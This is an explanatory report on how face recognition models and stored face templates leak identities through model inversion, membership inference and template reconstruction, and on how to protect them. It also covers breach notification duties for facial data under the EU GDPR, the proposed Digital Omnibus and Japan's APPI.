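In early work on model inversion, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) tested small models that recognised 40 people. The attacker used a person's name and access to the model to reconstruct a picture of that person. Paid online workers then tried to pick the person out of a line-up using the picture, and the more reliable workers succeeded up to 95 per cent of the time.

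*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) reports the strongest recent results. It tested attacks on networks trained to name the people in FaceScrub, a public set of celebrity photographs. The attacker had the complete model, a large collection of other faces and an image generator. A separate classifier checked whether each reconstruction showed the right person. Against a model without special protection, the standard attack succeeded 82.3 per cent of the time and an adjusted version 96.9 per cent.

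The adjustments had an even larger effect on models with published defences. One defence appeared to hold the attack's success rate to 10.5 per cent, but the rate rose to 69.2 per cent once the researchers adapted the attack. A developer who has tested a model against only one standard attack therefore has weak evidence that the faces used to train it are safe.

However, the 96.9 per cent figure may overstate how many of the pictures were recognisable portraits. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 27 combinations of attack, model and data. In one of them, the usual classifier counted 91.4 per cent of the reconstructions as successes. When Google's Gemini 2.0 model compared each reconstruction with real photographs, it identified only 28.4 per cent as the same person. Gemini was reasonably reliable, since in a separate test it recognised 93.8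 per cent of genuine matches and rejected 95.6 per cent of false ones. None of the 27 combinations reached a success rate of 80 per cent when Gemini was the judge.

Smith and colleagues also found that the success rate depends on the judge, though sometimes in the opposite direction. For one model, the usual classifier recognised 43.0 per cent of the reconstructions, while a classifier trained to rely more on visible features recognised 90.1 per cent of the same pictures. A single success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who or what judged the pictures. Even 28 per cent, though, is too high to ignore when assessing a claim of anonymity.

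These attacks need a model with a separate output for each person in the training set. The Lyon developer's network has these outputs only until the developer removes its temporary last layer. The results therefore apply most directly to copies of the network from training and to products that recognise a fixed list of people.

Models that combine pictures and text can also leak faces. In *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025), human judges recognised the right subject in 53 to 61 per cent of the images reconstructed from these models, across two sets of faces and one of dogs. The researchers also reconstructed celebrities' faces from LLaVA, a publicly released model.

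### Finding out who was in the training set

Membership inference is an attack that tries to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. It relies on the model behaving slightly differently with data it was trained on. In the best-known early experiment, in 2017, Shokri and colleagues tested models that Google's and Amazon's online services had built from shopping records, not faces. Their attacker could see only the models' outputs. Its median accuracy was 94 per cent for Google's service and 74 per cent for Amazon's, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

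Training a face recognition model pushes each person's templates closer together. If Ben's photographs were in the training set, his templates may therefore form a tighter cluster than those of someone whose photographs were not. In *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry*, Öztürk and Marcel (2026) measured this effect in 180 models. Their test required at least two photographs of a person and the templates the model computed from them.

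They paired people from the training set with people from outside it, and calculated how often the test scored the person from the training set higher. A result of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table gives the results of their combined test after 40 passes through the training data.

| People in the training set | Result |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.99–1.00 |
| 50,000 | 0.85–0.92 |
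| 100,000 | 0.68–0.80 |

The Lyon developer's training set covered 50,000 people, so a test like this could reveal a good deal about it. But a result well above chance can still be weak evidence about any one person. Suppose a test correctly flags 70 per cent of the people who were in a training set and wrongly flags 30 per cent of those who weren't, which is roughly the quality of the last row. If 100 of 10,000 people tested were in the set, the test flags 70 of them and 2,970 others, so only about 2 per cent of the people it flags were in the set.

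The choice of comparison photographs can also create a false signal, because pictures taken from the side produce looser clusters whether or not the person was in the training set. Öztürk and Marcel estimate that this alone can add 0.26 to the result, more than the 0.21 above chance that they attribute to training in their 100,000-person models. Someone who wants to prove that a developer used their photographs should compare them with similar photographs of people known not to be in the set.

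### How a real theft would differ

All these experiments used public or specially collected photographs, and the researchers chose what the attacker knew. A thief who downloads a gallery may not know which network produced it. In that case, the lower figures from Shen and colleagues are the better guide. If the stolen files include the software, the thief's position is much closer to that of the stronger attackers in the experiments.

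Kim and colleagues sent their pictures directly to Amazon's service and did not attack a deployed system. To unlock a real door or phone, a thief would have to show the picture to a camera, which would alter the image, and the system might also check for a live person. Han and colleagues tested one program for detecting fake faces. It easily rejected the blurred pictures from older methods, but realistic ones were more likely to pass.

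The experiments measure how often an attack works when someone tries it, not how many thieves try, so multiplying 83.7 per cent by the size of a stolen gallery would not predict the number of victims. A low success rate can also rise later, because a thief can keep the templates until better methods appear.

A thief often does not need to reconstruct a face from its template. Kita Mart's watchlist contains a facial image beside each template, so anyone who steals both already has the picture. With the right network, a thief can also match stolen templates to names, as the developer in the earlier example could with entry 4471.

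### Why a face cannot be reissued

After a password leak, the user chooses a new password unrelated to the old one. If Aiko enrols again after a template leak, the same network computes another template from the same face. In the earlier example her two templates scored 0.96, so the stolen one would still match. She also has to use the same face at her bank and at the airport.

*Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates* (2025) proposes training a new network after a leak, so that old templates no longer match new ones. Aiko's employer could do this, but would then have to recompute everyone's template. The stolen templates would be useless in the new system, but if a thief has already turned Aiko's into a convincing picture of her, the new network can compute a template from that picture too.

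### Protecting stored templates

**Encryption** does not change the templates, so it does not reduce accuracy. But an ordinary system, like the gate in the EDPB's encrypted airport database, has to decrypt a template to compare it. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by comparing templates in encrypted form, but it needs much more computing. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Scalable Face Retrieval via Cancelable Product Quantization*, describe this as a significant problem for searching faces. Someone must also keep the decryption key safe. Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026), in *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect*, rejected homomorphic encryption for distributing humanitarian aid because of both the computing and the key. Encryption also does not hide the scores that a service shows to outsiders, and the attack on Rekognition needed only those scores.

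**Cancellable templates** are templates that an organisation has altered with secret numbers and can replace after a leak. The international standard ISO/IEC 24745 requires that reversing them is infeasible, that the organisation can revoke them, that outsiders cannot link two versions from the same person, and that recognition still works well.

PolyProtect, one such method, takes five numbers at a time from a template, raises each to a secret power, multiplies it by a secret coefficient and adds the results. In a simplified version with two numbers, if Aiko's are 0.6 and 0.8 and the secret formula is 3 × (first number)² − 2 × (second number), the system stores −0.52. The pair 0 and 0.26 gives the same result, so −0.52 alone does not reveal which pair she had.

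A full template produces many such results, which together reveal more. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues found that an attacker who knows the secret numbers can sometimes recover a close approximation of the original template if the operator chose those numbers at random. They therefore propose testing each choice of numbers with an attack and rejecting it if the recovered template matches at a threshold loose enough to accept one stranger in five. This makes recovery much harder, but the researchers showed this only for the attacks they tried.

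Han and colleagues trained their reconstruction method directly on protected templates. The averages below come from their results for the same four recognition systems.

| Template | Reconstructions accepted |
|---|---|
| No template protection | 83.1% |
| MLP-Hash, with one secret for everybody | 66.2% |
| SlerpFace | 28.0% |
| PolyProtect, with a secret for each person | 19.6% |

The protection reduces accuracy. PolyProtect shortens a template of 512 numbers to 103 if its groups of five don't overlap, or to 508 if they overlap as much as possible. The longer version allows more accurate recognition but is easier to reverse, although choosing the secret numbers carefully largely removes that disadvantage. In *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems* (2025), however, PolyProtect cut the error rate of a very poor fingerprint system from 40.2 to 7.1 per cent,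 because each person's secret numbers also helped to tell people apart. When an impostor had those numbers, the error rates for both faces and fingerprints were nearly always higher than without protection.

Separate secrets also make it hard to find one person enrolled under two names, which an aid agency may need to do to stop people collecting aid twice. In *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings* (2026), Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel show that one well-chosen secret for the whole system can still resist their attack. But anyone with the protected file can then link a person's entries within it.

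Not every protected template is safe. Fuzzy extractors derive a stable secret key from measurements that vary slightly, such as two photographs of the same face. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) reports recovering face images from the data that an existing fuzzy extractor produces.

**On-device storage** limits a thief who takes one phone to at most one template. It does not reduce accuracy, but it works only for verification. Splitting each template between servers gives weaker protection. Even with less than 30 per cent of a template's numbers, Han and colleagues produced faces that one recognition system accepted 32.5 per cent of the time.

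### Protecting a trained model

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect a model. Suppose a developer trains a model once with Ben's photographs and once without them. Under the basic definition, no result may be more than e^ε times as likely in one case as in the other. The developer chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more protection. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, but at ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000, which is a very weak guarantee.

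In practice, the training software limits how far each example can change the parameters and adds random noise. Abadi and colleagues, who introduced the usual method in 2016, tested it on small pictures of ten kinds of object. Accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to 73 per cent at ε = 8. Later methods lose less accuracy, but a face recognition network has to learn much finer differences than those between kinds of object. The limit also needs to apply to each person, not just each photograph. Öztürk and Marcel's training set had about 19 photographs per person, so protecting each picture separately would protect the person much less.

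Training a model with differential privacy does not protect the templates in a stolen gallery. An operator could also add noise to the stored templates, but only a limited amount, because a door system can recognise someone only if the stored template still closely matches their face.

The developer can also make it harder to tell whose faces were in the training data by training for less time or on more people. In Öztürk and Marcel's models, larger training sets generally improved recognition too. Smaller sets, though, more easily meet the GDPR's necessity test. Replacing 50,000 strangers with 5,000 paid volunteers would help the Lyon developer's legal case, but it would probably make it easier for outsiders to tell who the volunteers were.

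Artificial faces avoid part of this problem because the people pictured do not exist, but the generator that made them usually learned from real photographs. *Have I Seen You?* (2026) reports tests on 11 recognition models in which an attack identified the artificial training set every time and the real dataset behind the generator in 54.5 per cent of cases. The attack identified datasets, not individuals, but it could still show a regulator where a developer's faces came from.

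## Notifying a facial data breach in the EU

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, an organisation that loses control of facial data must notify its data protection authority, within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires it to tell the people affected as well. The proposed Digital Omnibus would require organisations to notify the authority only of high-risk breaches and would extend the deadline to 96 hours.

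The bank that bought the Lyon developer's recognition network, for example, keeps the names, enrolment photographs and face templates of its 2,000 employees on a cloud company's servers.

### What counts as a breach

Under Article 4(12) of the GDPR, a personal data breach is a breach of security, accidental or deliberate, that leads to personal data being destroyed, lost, altered, or disclosed or accessed without authorisation. The EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) distinguish breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and one incident can involve all three.

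Copying the bank's gallery is a breach of confidentiality. Replacing an employee's template with an intruder's is a breach of integrity. This may be more dangerous than theft, because the door then opens for the intruder and the log shows the employee's name. Ransomware that locks the gallery is a breach of availability, even if nobody has copied any faces.

Unlawful use of data is not always a breach. If the bank starts using the facial templates from its door system to check when staff come back from lunch, it deliberately breaks the rules, but its security has not failed, so it has nothing to report under Article 33.

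### When the 72 hours start

The notification period starts when the controller becomes aware of the breach. The EDPB considers a controller aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The controller may first investigate briefly to find out whether this has happened.

Suppose the bank's monitoring software flags a large download at 16:00 on Thursday, and at 10:00 on Friday its technicians confirm that someone has copied the gallery. The bank became aware on Friday and, because weekends count towards the 72 hours, should plan to notify by 10:00 on Monday. If it had left Thursday's alert unread for a week, it could not use that delay to argue that the 72 hours started later. If a stranger emails the bank claiming to have the gallery, it should check the claim immediately. If the email includes real templates with the right names, little more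 investigation is needed to confirm the breach.

Late notification can be expensive even when the breach is small. The Dutch authority fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a 2019 breach 22 days late. The maximum fine for violating Article 33 or 34 is €10 million or, for companies, 2 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

If the cloud company, as processor, discovers the intrusion, it must tell the bank without undue delay. It should not wait to assess how serious the risk is, because that is the bank's job. In the EDPB's view, the bank becomes aware of the breach once the cloud company has told it.

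A controller can still be fined if its processor is slow to report a breach to it. In 2020 the Irish authority fined Twitter's European company €450,000, partly for late notification. The American parent company, which was the processor, had not promptly told the European company about a breach, and the authority considered that the European company should have known earlier. The bank's contract should therefore give the cloud company a deadline in hours and a telephone number that someone answers at weekends.

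The Lyon developer may have no such duty to the bank, because it is not a processor if it only sold the software and never handles the bank's data. The bank would then need a separate contract clause requiring the developer to report, for example, a flaw that lets outsiders download templates.

### Assessing the risk to people whose faces leaked

The controller has to consider how severe the consequences could be and how likely they are. In its guidelines, the EDPB recommends criteria that include the type of breach and the nature, sensitivity and volume of the data. They also include how easily someone could identify the people affected, whether those people are vulnerable, how many there are and what kind of organisation lost the data.

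For facial data, the bank should find out:

- whether the thief also has names or photographs
- whether the thief has the network that produced the templates
- whether the data were encrypted and the key is safe
- whether the same faces give access to anything else, such as a payment app
- whether anyone in the gallery would be in danger if recognised

Because nobody can reissue a face, the bank should not look only at what a thief could do this week.

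Under the guidelines, controllers should consider damage likely when a breach involves certain sensitive data, such as health, religion or criminal convictions. The list follows the wording of Recital 75 of the GDPR and does not include biometric data. Template leaks may therefore carry no presumption of harm, but this helps controllers very little because they still have to assess the actual risk.

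The EDPB's other guidelines on the subject, 01/2021, apply the rules to 18 fictitious breaches. A summary on JD Supra, a legal news site, calls the examples representative, though only "somewhat" helpful. Two of the scenarios show how encryption affects the duty to notify. In one, burglars steal two tablets containing children's data from a day care centre. The centre need not notify anyone, because it had encrypted the tablets, protected them with a strong password and kept a backup of the data. In the other, a thief takes an unencrypted laptop with the names, addresses and dates of birth of more than 100,000 customers, and the company has to notify both the authority and the customers.

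### A severity score for two galleries

Guidelines 9/2022 also refer controllers to a scoring method that experts from the Greek and German data protection authorities developed with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's *Recommendations for a methodology of the assessment of severity of personal data* (2013) use this formula:

severity = processing context × ease of identification + circumstances of the breach

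The starting score for processing context ranges from 1 for simple data, such as contact details, to 4 for sensitive data, and the controller can adjust it to fit the case. Ease of identification is scored from 0.25 to 1. The circumstances of the breach add as much as 0.5 each for loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and another 0.5 for malicious intent. A result below 2 is low, 2 to just under 3 is medium, 3 to just under 4 is high, and 4 or more is very high.

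Suppose a hacker steals the bank's gallery and offers it for sale. Templates used for identification are special category data, so the context scores 4. The file links names to clear photographs, so identification scores 1. An unknown number of buyers adds 0.5 and malicious intent another 0.5. The severity is 4 × 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 5, which is very high.

If the hacker gets only encrypted templates labelled with random numbers, and the key and the list of names are safe elsewhere, the context score is still 4 but identification falls to 0.25. That is the score for a code that nobody can link to a person without a separate database. The severity is then 4 × 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, at the bottom of the medium range. If the bank scores confidentiality at 0 because it has no evidence that anyone can read the file, the severity is 1.5, which is low.

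| What the hacker takes | Context | Identification | Circumstances | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named gallery with photographs | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5, very high |
| Readable templates without names, which the hacker can match to photographs | 4 | 0.75 | 1 | 4, very high |
| Readable templates without names, which the hacker cannot match | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 2, medium |
| Encrypted templates without names | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 2, medium, with a flag for encryption |

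The method has no score for matching templates to photographs. The 0.75 in the second row is the method's score for a clear picture with no other information attached, used here because a readable template and the right network give a hacker a similar starting point.

The last two rows get the same score because the formula leaves out encryption, although losing readable templates is plainly worse. A separate flag records encryption, to show the authority that the real impact may be much smaller. A second flag records whether the breach affects more than 100 people, so a gallery of 2,000 employees scores the same as a gallery of 200.

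ENISA published the method in December 2013 as a working document, more than two years before the EU adopted the GDPR, and planned to turn it into a finished tool. Its examples of sensitive data include health and sexual life but not biometrics. It classifies login details by what they unlock, so a controller could argue that an office-door template is only a credential for simple data. The context would then score 1 and the stolen named gallery only 2, which seems far too low for something its owner can't change. The scoring table also has an error in one row for sensitive data, which describes a reduction of 1 but lowers the score from 4 to 1.

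ENISA warns that the scores have no legal consequences in themselves, and lets the authorities decide which level should lead to notification. The calculation is most useful as a record of the controller's reasoning. A bank that scores its breach at 2 must still decide whether the breach is unlikely to put its staff at risk, which is the test in Article 33.

### Notifying the authority and the people affected

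The notification must describe the breach, its likely consequences and what the controller has done about it, and give a contact point. Where possible, it must also include the kinds and approximate numbers of people and records involved. The bank can notify by Monday with what it knows and add the rest later. If it notifies after 72 hours, it must explain the delay.

A company with establishments in several member states normally notifies the authority in the state where its main establishment is. Until March 2023, EDPB guidance directed a company with no EU establishment to the authority in the country where its EU representative was based. Under the current version, as Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Version 2 of Guidelines on personal data breach notification under GDPR* explains, having a representative is not enough to use the one-stop-shop system, and the company must notify the authority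 in every member state where affected people live. If a photo app run from California leaks facial data from users in France, Italy and Spain, its operator must notify three authorities within the same 72 hours.

If the risk is high, Article 34 also requires the controller to tell the people affected in plain language and without undue delay, though it sets no deadline in hours. The bank should message each employee separately rather than announce the breach in a staff newsletter. The message should explain what was in the file and what employees can do, such as switching off face login in other apps and being wary of video calls that appear to come from colleagues.

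The controller need not tell the people affected if it had made the data unintelligible to the thief, for example by encryption, or if it has since removed the high risk. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead. A shop whose watchlist contains faces but no names will probably have to do this. If the authority disagrees with the controller's assessment, it can order the controller to inform people.

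The controller must record every breach, including those it doesn't report. The record must cover the facts, the effects and the remedy, and the EDPB recommends adding the reasons for not notifying. If someone later steals the key to the encrypted templates, the bank must reassess the risk and may then have to report the breach.

### The Discord identity photographs

In 2025 attackers went through a customer service provider to obtain pictures of identity documents that users had sent to Discord, a chat platform. *Discord Confirms 70,000 Government IDs Exposed in Third-Party Breach* (Dissent, 2025) dates the incident to 20 September. Discord made it public on 3 October. On 8 October it estimated that about 70,000 accounts might have had identity photographs exposed, according to SecurityWeek. The provider had used these photographs to review appeals about users' ages. The attackers also took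 names, email addresses, billing information and messages to the support teams.

The attackers claimed to have more than 2.1 million identity photographs, 30 times Discord's figure, and 1.5 terabytes of data in total. Discord rejected those numbers. In a statement of 9 October, quoted by Fortune (2026), it also stressed that the breach was at the provider, 5CA, not at Discord. 5CA denied that anyone had hacked its systems.

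Discord emailed the affected users, as Notebookcheck reported at the time, and said it had notified the relevant data protection authorities. The public announcement came thirteen days after the incident. Outsiders cannot tell from these dates whether Discord met the 72-hour deadline, because the period starts when the controller becomes aware of the breach, and notifications to authorities are usually confidential. The controller's duties are the same even if it blames its provider. If 5CA was a processor, its duty was to notify Discord.

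The leaked files were facial images and not biometric data, but this classification is a very poor measure of the danger. An identity card shows a sharp, frontal photograph next to a name and date of birth. ENISA's method gives the highest identification score to an identity card with a name or picture. But if the controller treats the card as simple data and makes no adjustment, the severity score is only 1 × 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. The score can rise if the people are minors, which is a real possibility when the files come from appeals about age.

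### Models and unnamed templates

The guidelines deal with databases, laptops and misdirected letters, and they do not settle what a controller should do when a trained model leaks.

Suppose a departing engineer copies the Lyon developer's recognition network. The argument for notification is based on the premise that a model can contain personal data, which the EDPB accepts in Opinion 28/2024. If this one does, the engineer has gained unauthorised access to those data. The Council of the EU makes a similar assumption in the recitals of its June draft of the Omnibus, where it discusses sensitive data "memorised" in a model and calls for safeguards against data leakage.

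The developer can argue that an anonymous model contains no personal data, so its theft is a loss of trade secrets and Article 33 does not apply. This argument holds only if the developer tested the model before the theft on the assumption that an attacker would have all its parameters. If the developer claimed anonymity because customers could only send queries, the theft has removed the basis for that claim. The developer can also argue that the training photographs were already on the web. Prior publication lowers the risk for people who published their own portraits, but not for volunteers whose participation was confidential.

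The developer should treat the theft of a copy that still has its temporary last layer like the theft of a gallery. If the finished network is stolen, notification is the safer choice unless the developer has good test results on file.

In the second case, a user asks an image generator for a portrait, and it produces a recognisable face from its training data. The developer can argue that this is a defect in the product or unlawful processing, but not a "breach of security", because nobody got past any security measure. However, Article 4(12) includes accidental disclosure, and the EDPB's examples include letters and emails that staff sent to the wrong person. If the developer had installed a filter to stop the model from reproducing training pictures and the filter failed, the case closely resembles a misdirected email. The comparison is weaker if there was never any filter, although it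 would be odd if a developer could avoid the duty to notify by taking no precautions.

The risk then depends on the content of the picture. If one user receives a politician's press photograph, that user has learned nothing private. A generator that reproduces a patient's face from a hospital's collection, with the diagnosis in the caption, could cause serious harm. The developer also has to establish that the face is a copy and not a chance resemblance. If a complaint includes both the output and the original photograph, the developer can check quickly and will probably become aware of the breach as soon as it has compared the two.

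In the third case, a hacker publishes the bank's templates without names or photographs. This is very likely a breach, because the bank's security has failed and the templates are personal data for the bank, which has the list of names. That holds even if, as the bank might argue from *EDPS v SRB*, the data are not personal for anyone who can't identify its staff.

The better argument against notification is that someone who doesn't know which network made the templates will find it difficult to reconstruct or match the faces. However, published files stay available, and the next person to download them may know the network or guess it from the length of the lists. The bank therefore can't rely on the first hacker's ignorance of the network to show that harm is unlikely. It should notify the authority, and tell its staff too if the network is easy to obtain.

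The answer could differ if the bank gave a statistician the same file without the names or the network, and the statistician lost it. If the data are not personal for the statistician, Article 33 does not apply to the statistician. KIberblick notes that under the Council's proposed Article 25a, anyone who processes data on another's behalf would stay within the GDPR. The cloud company, as a processor, could therefore not argue that the data are not personal for it, and would still have to tell the bank about a leak of unnamed templates.

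### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Commission proposed three main changes to Article 33. Controllers would notify the authority only if a breach is likely to result in a high risk, they would have 96 hours instead of 72, and they would report through a single entry point for the whole EU. The threshold for telling the people affected would not change.

The Council kept the first two changes and rejected the third. KIberblick reports that under the October position each country would have its own entry point, which would also accept reports under cybersecurity laws such as NIS2. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that there would be an information point at EU level. Under the June draft from the Council of the EU, controllers would continue to report directly to the data protection authority until a national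 entry point exists.

Under the same draft, the EDPB would publish a common notification form and lists of circumstances that do and do not create a high risk. In the Commission's version, the EDPB would only prepare proposals for the Commission. The lists could matter more for facial data than the extra day. If the high-risk list included breaches of unencrypted face templates, much of the argument about scores would be unnecessary.

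The table applies the current rules and the proposed threshold to the earlier examples and to a new one, in which a departing manager copies a directory containing the names and badge photographs of the bank's staff, but no templates. The new example resembles one of the EDPB's 18 cases, in which an employee copies customers' contact details before leaving and the company has to notify the authority but not the customers.

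| Breach | Authority now | People now | Authority under the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker steals the named gallery | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hacker steals encrypted templates without names; key and backup are safe | No | No | No |
| Hacker publishes readable templates without names | Yes | Contested | Contested |
| Departing manager copies names and badge photographs | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
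| Attackers take identity photographs, as at Discord | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer copies the finished recognition network | Contested | Probably not | Probably not |
| Generator reproduces one press photograph | Contested | Probably not | No |

The manager's directory is the clearest example of a breach that the authority would no longer hear about. The bank would still have to record it, because the June draft keeps the duty to document breaches.

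The EDPB and the EDPS supported the higher threshold and the longer deadline in their joint opinion of February 2026. Authorities would receive fewer reports of minor incidents, and controllers would apply one risk test instead of two. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the Council's removal of several other changes to the GDPR, including a new definition of personal data, but did not list the breach threshold among the removals.

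In *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (Diario Sabemos, 2026), Josep Jover warns against confusing less bureaucracy with fewer safeguards. The main danger in the breach rules is that controllers assess their own failures. At present, a bank that wrongly rates a template leak as a moderate risk still has to notify the authority, which can disagree and order it to inform its staff. Under the proposal, a bank that made the same mistake would tell neither the authority nor its staff. This is a particular concern with facial data, because a controller that regards templates as meaningless numbers is likely to underestimate the risk. A specific entry for templates on the EDPB's list would reduce the danger.

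The dispute over the entry point is mostly about workload. An airport operator hit by hackers may have to report the same incident under both the GDPR and NIS2, which requires a first warning within 24 hours, so a shared form would save work. But some governments have already built national systems, and in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), Luxembourg objected that adopting an open-source system suggested by Estonia would probably force those countries to rebuild functions that already work.

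National entry points would help companies outside the EU least. The California photo app would still have to deal with France, Italy and Spain separately, whereas a single European portal might have let it file once. White reports that the Council's position includes provisions on cross-border notification, but how much they help such a company will depend on the text that Parliament and the Council finally agree on.

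## Notifying a facial data breach in Japan, and one breach worked under both laws

Under Article 26 of the APPI, a Japanese company has to report a facial data breach to the PPC and tell the people affected only if the breach fits one of four triggers. The theft of a single face template fits a trigger, but an accidental exposure of 900 templates may not. Under the GDPR, the company would start by assessing the risk.

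These rules apply now. The 2026 amendment will let businesses skip notifying individuals in some low-risk cases once its main part takes effect, no later than 16 July 2028.

### The four triggers

Article 26 covers the leak, loss or damage of personal data, which the APPI defines as personal information in a searchable database. A gallery of templates meets that definition. Article 7 of the Enforcement Rules sets out the triggers for notification. The examples below come from 2022 slides by the PPC's secretariat.

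| Trigger | Fewest people | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Special care-required information | 1 | Results of employees' health checks |
| Risk of financial loss through misuse | 1 | Credit card numbers |
| Suspected wrongful purpose | 1 | Hacking |
| More than 1,000 people | 1,001 | A settings error that makes data visible online |

A suspected breach is enough to require a report under any of the four categories. For cyberattacks, the signs Watanabe lists include traces of an outsider taking data from the server and infection with malware known to steal information. The duty to report applies regardless of fault, as a lawyer explained in JIPDEC's 2024 seminar Q&A, so even a company with excellent security must report.

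Face templates alone do not meet the sensitive-data trigger, because they are not special care-required information. The amendment will not change this, since it puts them in a separate category. But other information in the same file can meet the trigger. If an entry on Kita Mart's watchlist records a conviction or an arrest, the supermarket must report a leak of that entry. This trigger does not apply if the entries record only that a manager saw people leave with unpaid goods. In a set of enrolment photographs, a single picture of someone with an obvious disability could be enough to meet it.

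The financial-loss trigger depends on what a thief could do with the data. The PPC's secretariat counts a leaked card number on its own, and a leaked login name and password together if the service handles payments. A leak of bank account details alone does not automatically count.

In a shop where customers pay with their faces, the database links each template to an account, so the template serves as a password. The shop should report a leak of these templates even if, as it can argue, a thief would first have to reconstruct the face and get it past the camera. The trigger requires only a risk of loss, and researchers have reconstructed faces that many recognition systems accept. The case for reporting is weaker if the template only opens a gym door. A thief might try the reconstructed face at the member's bank, but the secretariat's examples concern data that give much more direct access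 to money.

The wrongful-purpose trigger covers most deliberate attacks on facial data, including theft by an employee. An official leaflet for businesses also lists stolen storage media and ransomware that makes the data unrecoverable. Since April 2024, the trigger has also covered information that a business is about to collect for its database. If an attacker alters a gym's enrolment page to receive members' selfies, the gym must report the breach even if it never received the pictures. If the attacker instead builds a fake copy of the page on another site, the gym has no duty to report, in Watanabe's view, because nobody has acted against the gym itself.

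The last trigger depends on the number of people affected, not the number of files. A leak of 1,200 photographs of 400 people does not meet it, and neither does a leak that affects exactly 1,000 people.

### What companies reported last year

The PPC and the ministries that receive reports on its behalf handled 17,139 reports from private bodies in the year to March 2026, down from 19,056 the year before. These figures come from a summary of the PPC's annual report by Watanabe and a colleague.

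| Trigger | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Special care-required information | 10,603 | 61.9% |
| Suspected wrongful purpose | 3,822 | 22.3% |
| Risk of financial loss | 3,525 | 20.6% |
| More than 1,000 people | 883 | 5.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one breach can meet several triggers. Most incidents were small and did not involve hacking. In 93.6 per cent of the reports, 1,000 people or fewer were affected. More than three quarters of the reports made directly to the PPC concerned only paper. Staff at the reporting organisations handed or sent something to the wrong person in 8,961 cases, while unauthorised access, including attacks on contractors, accounted for 1,256.

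The figures contain little information about facial data. They separate customers' information from employees', but they do not separate face templates from other records. They also leave out most accidental leaks of small face galleries, because companies do not have to report them.

The PPC follows up on reports by checking the notice to individuals, the analysis of the cause and the measures to prevent a repeat. That year it issued guidance or advice 455 times, but made only two recommendations and issued one order. Its best-known cases concerned brokers who sold lists of names. After hacking incidents, it criticised failures such as known flaws in remote-access equipment, easily guessed passwords and databases open to outsiders. It also criticised companies whose poor internal communication had seriously delayed their reports.

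### Encryption and contractors

Article 7 excludes data from all four triggers if the business had applied advanced encryption or other measures needed to protect people's rights. In its Q&A, the PPC sets two conditions for encryption to qualify. The encryption must make the data hard for an outsider to read by the standards of the time, for example by using a cipher on the government's recommended list. The business must also control the means of decryption, for example by keeping the key apart from the data and protecting it from leaks.

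An ordinary template does not qualify for the exclusion, because anyone with the right network can use it. An operator has a better argument for altered templates such as PolyProtect's, but researchers have reconstructed usable faces from some of those too, so the operator should not count on it.

If a contractor leaks the data, both the contractor and its client must in principle report and notify. The company that runs Kita Mart's matching need not do either if it promptly gives Kita Mart the information that a report requires. Kita Mart then reports to the PPC and informs the people affected. Kita Mart's time limit starts, at the latest, when the contractor tells it about the leak.

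Under the PPC's guidance, a cloud company that stores the gallery but has agreed not to handle the personal data in it is not a contractor. Only the client has to report a breach, so it needs a contract clause requiring the cloud company to give it the facts quickly. Contracts will matter more under the amendment, because Watanabe expects the amendment's exemption for contractors that only follow instructions to depend on a contract that covers incident reporting, among other things.

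### Two reports and a notice

A business reports to the PPC in two stages. The preliminary report is due "promptly", which the PPC's secretariat takes to mean within about three to five days of learning of the breach. The final report is due within 30 days, or 60 if the business suspects the breach was committed for a wrongful purpose. Under the PPC's general guidelines, a business learns of a breach when any of its departments does. The day of discovery is day one of the period for the final report. Weekends and holidays count, but if the last day falls on one, the deadline moves to the next working day.

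The preliminary deadline is less exact. In an official sample report by a contractor, the company discovers a leak on 2 May and first reports it on 7 May. That is the sixth day if 2 May counts as day one, though three public holidays fall in between. A company should still aim to report by the fifth day.

Article 8 of the Enforcement Rules lists nine items for the reports:

- an outline of what happened
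- the kinds of personal data
- the number of people
- the cause
- any further harm, or risk of it
- what the business has done for the people affected
- any public announcement
- measures to prevent a repeat
- anything else that is relevant

In the preliminary report, the business has to include only what it knows at the time. In the final report, it must cover every item, and if it still can't establish some of them, it must supply them as soon as it can.

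The business must give the people affected a shorter account, covering the outline of the breach, the kinds of data, the cause, the further harm or risk, and other relevant information. It must do so promptly in light of the circumstances, but the law sets no fixed number of days. If the business cannot reasonably contact them, it may take other measures, such as a public announcement with a telephone number. Kita Mart would have to use such measures for a watchlist without names.

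Missing a reporting deadline carries a much lighter penalty in Japan than in the EU. The PPC cannot fine a company directly for a late report, and the new surcharge will not apply to poor security. But a company that disobeys a PPC order can be fined up to ¥100 million under criminal law.

### Forms for cyberattacks

A hacked company may have to inform the PPC, the police and the ministry responsible for its industry while it is still trying to stop the attack. Watanabe explains that, since 1 October 2025, common forms have reduced the repetition in these reports for ransomware and for attacks that overload a system with traffic.

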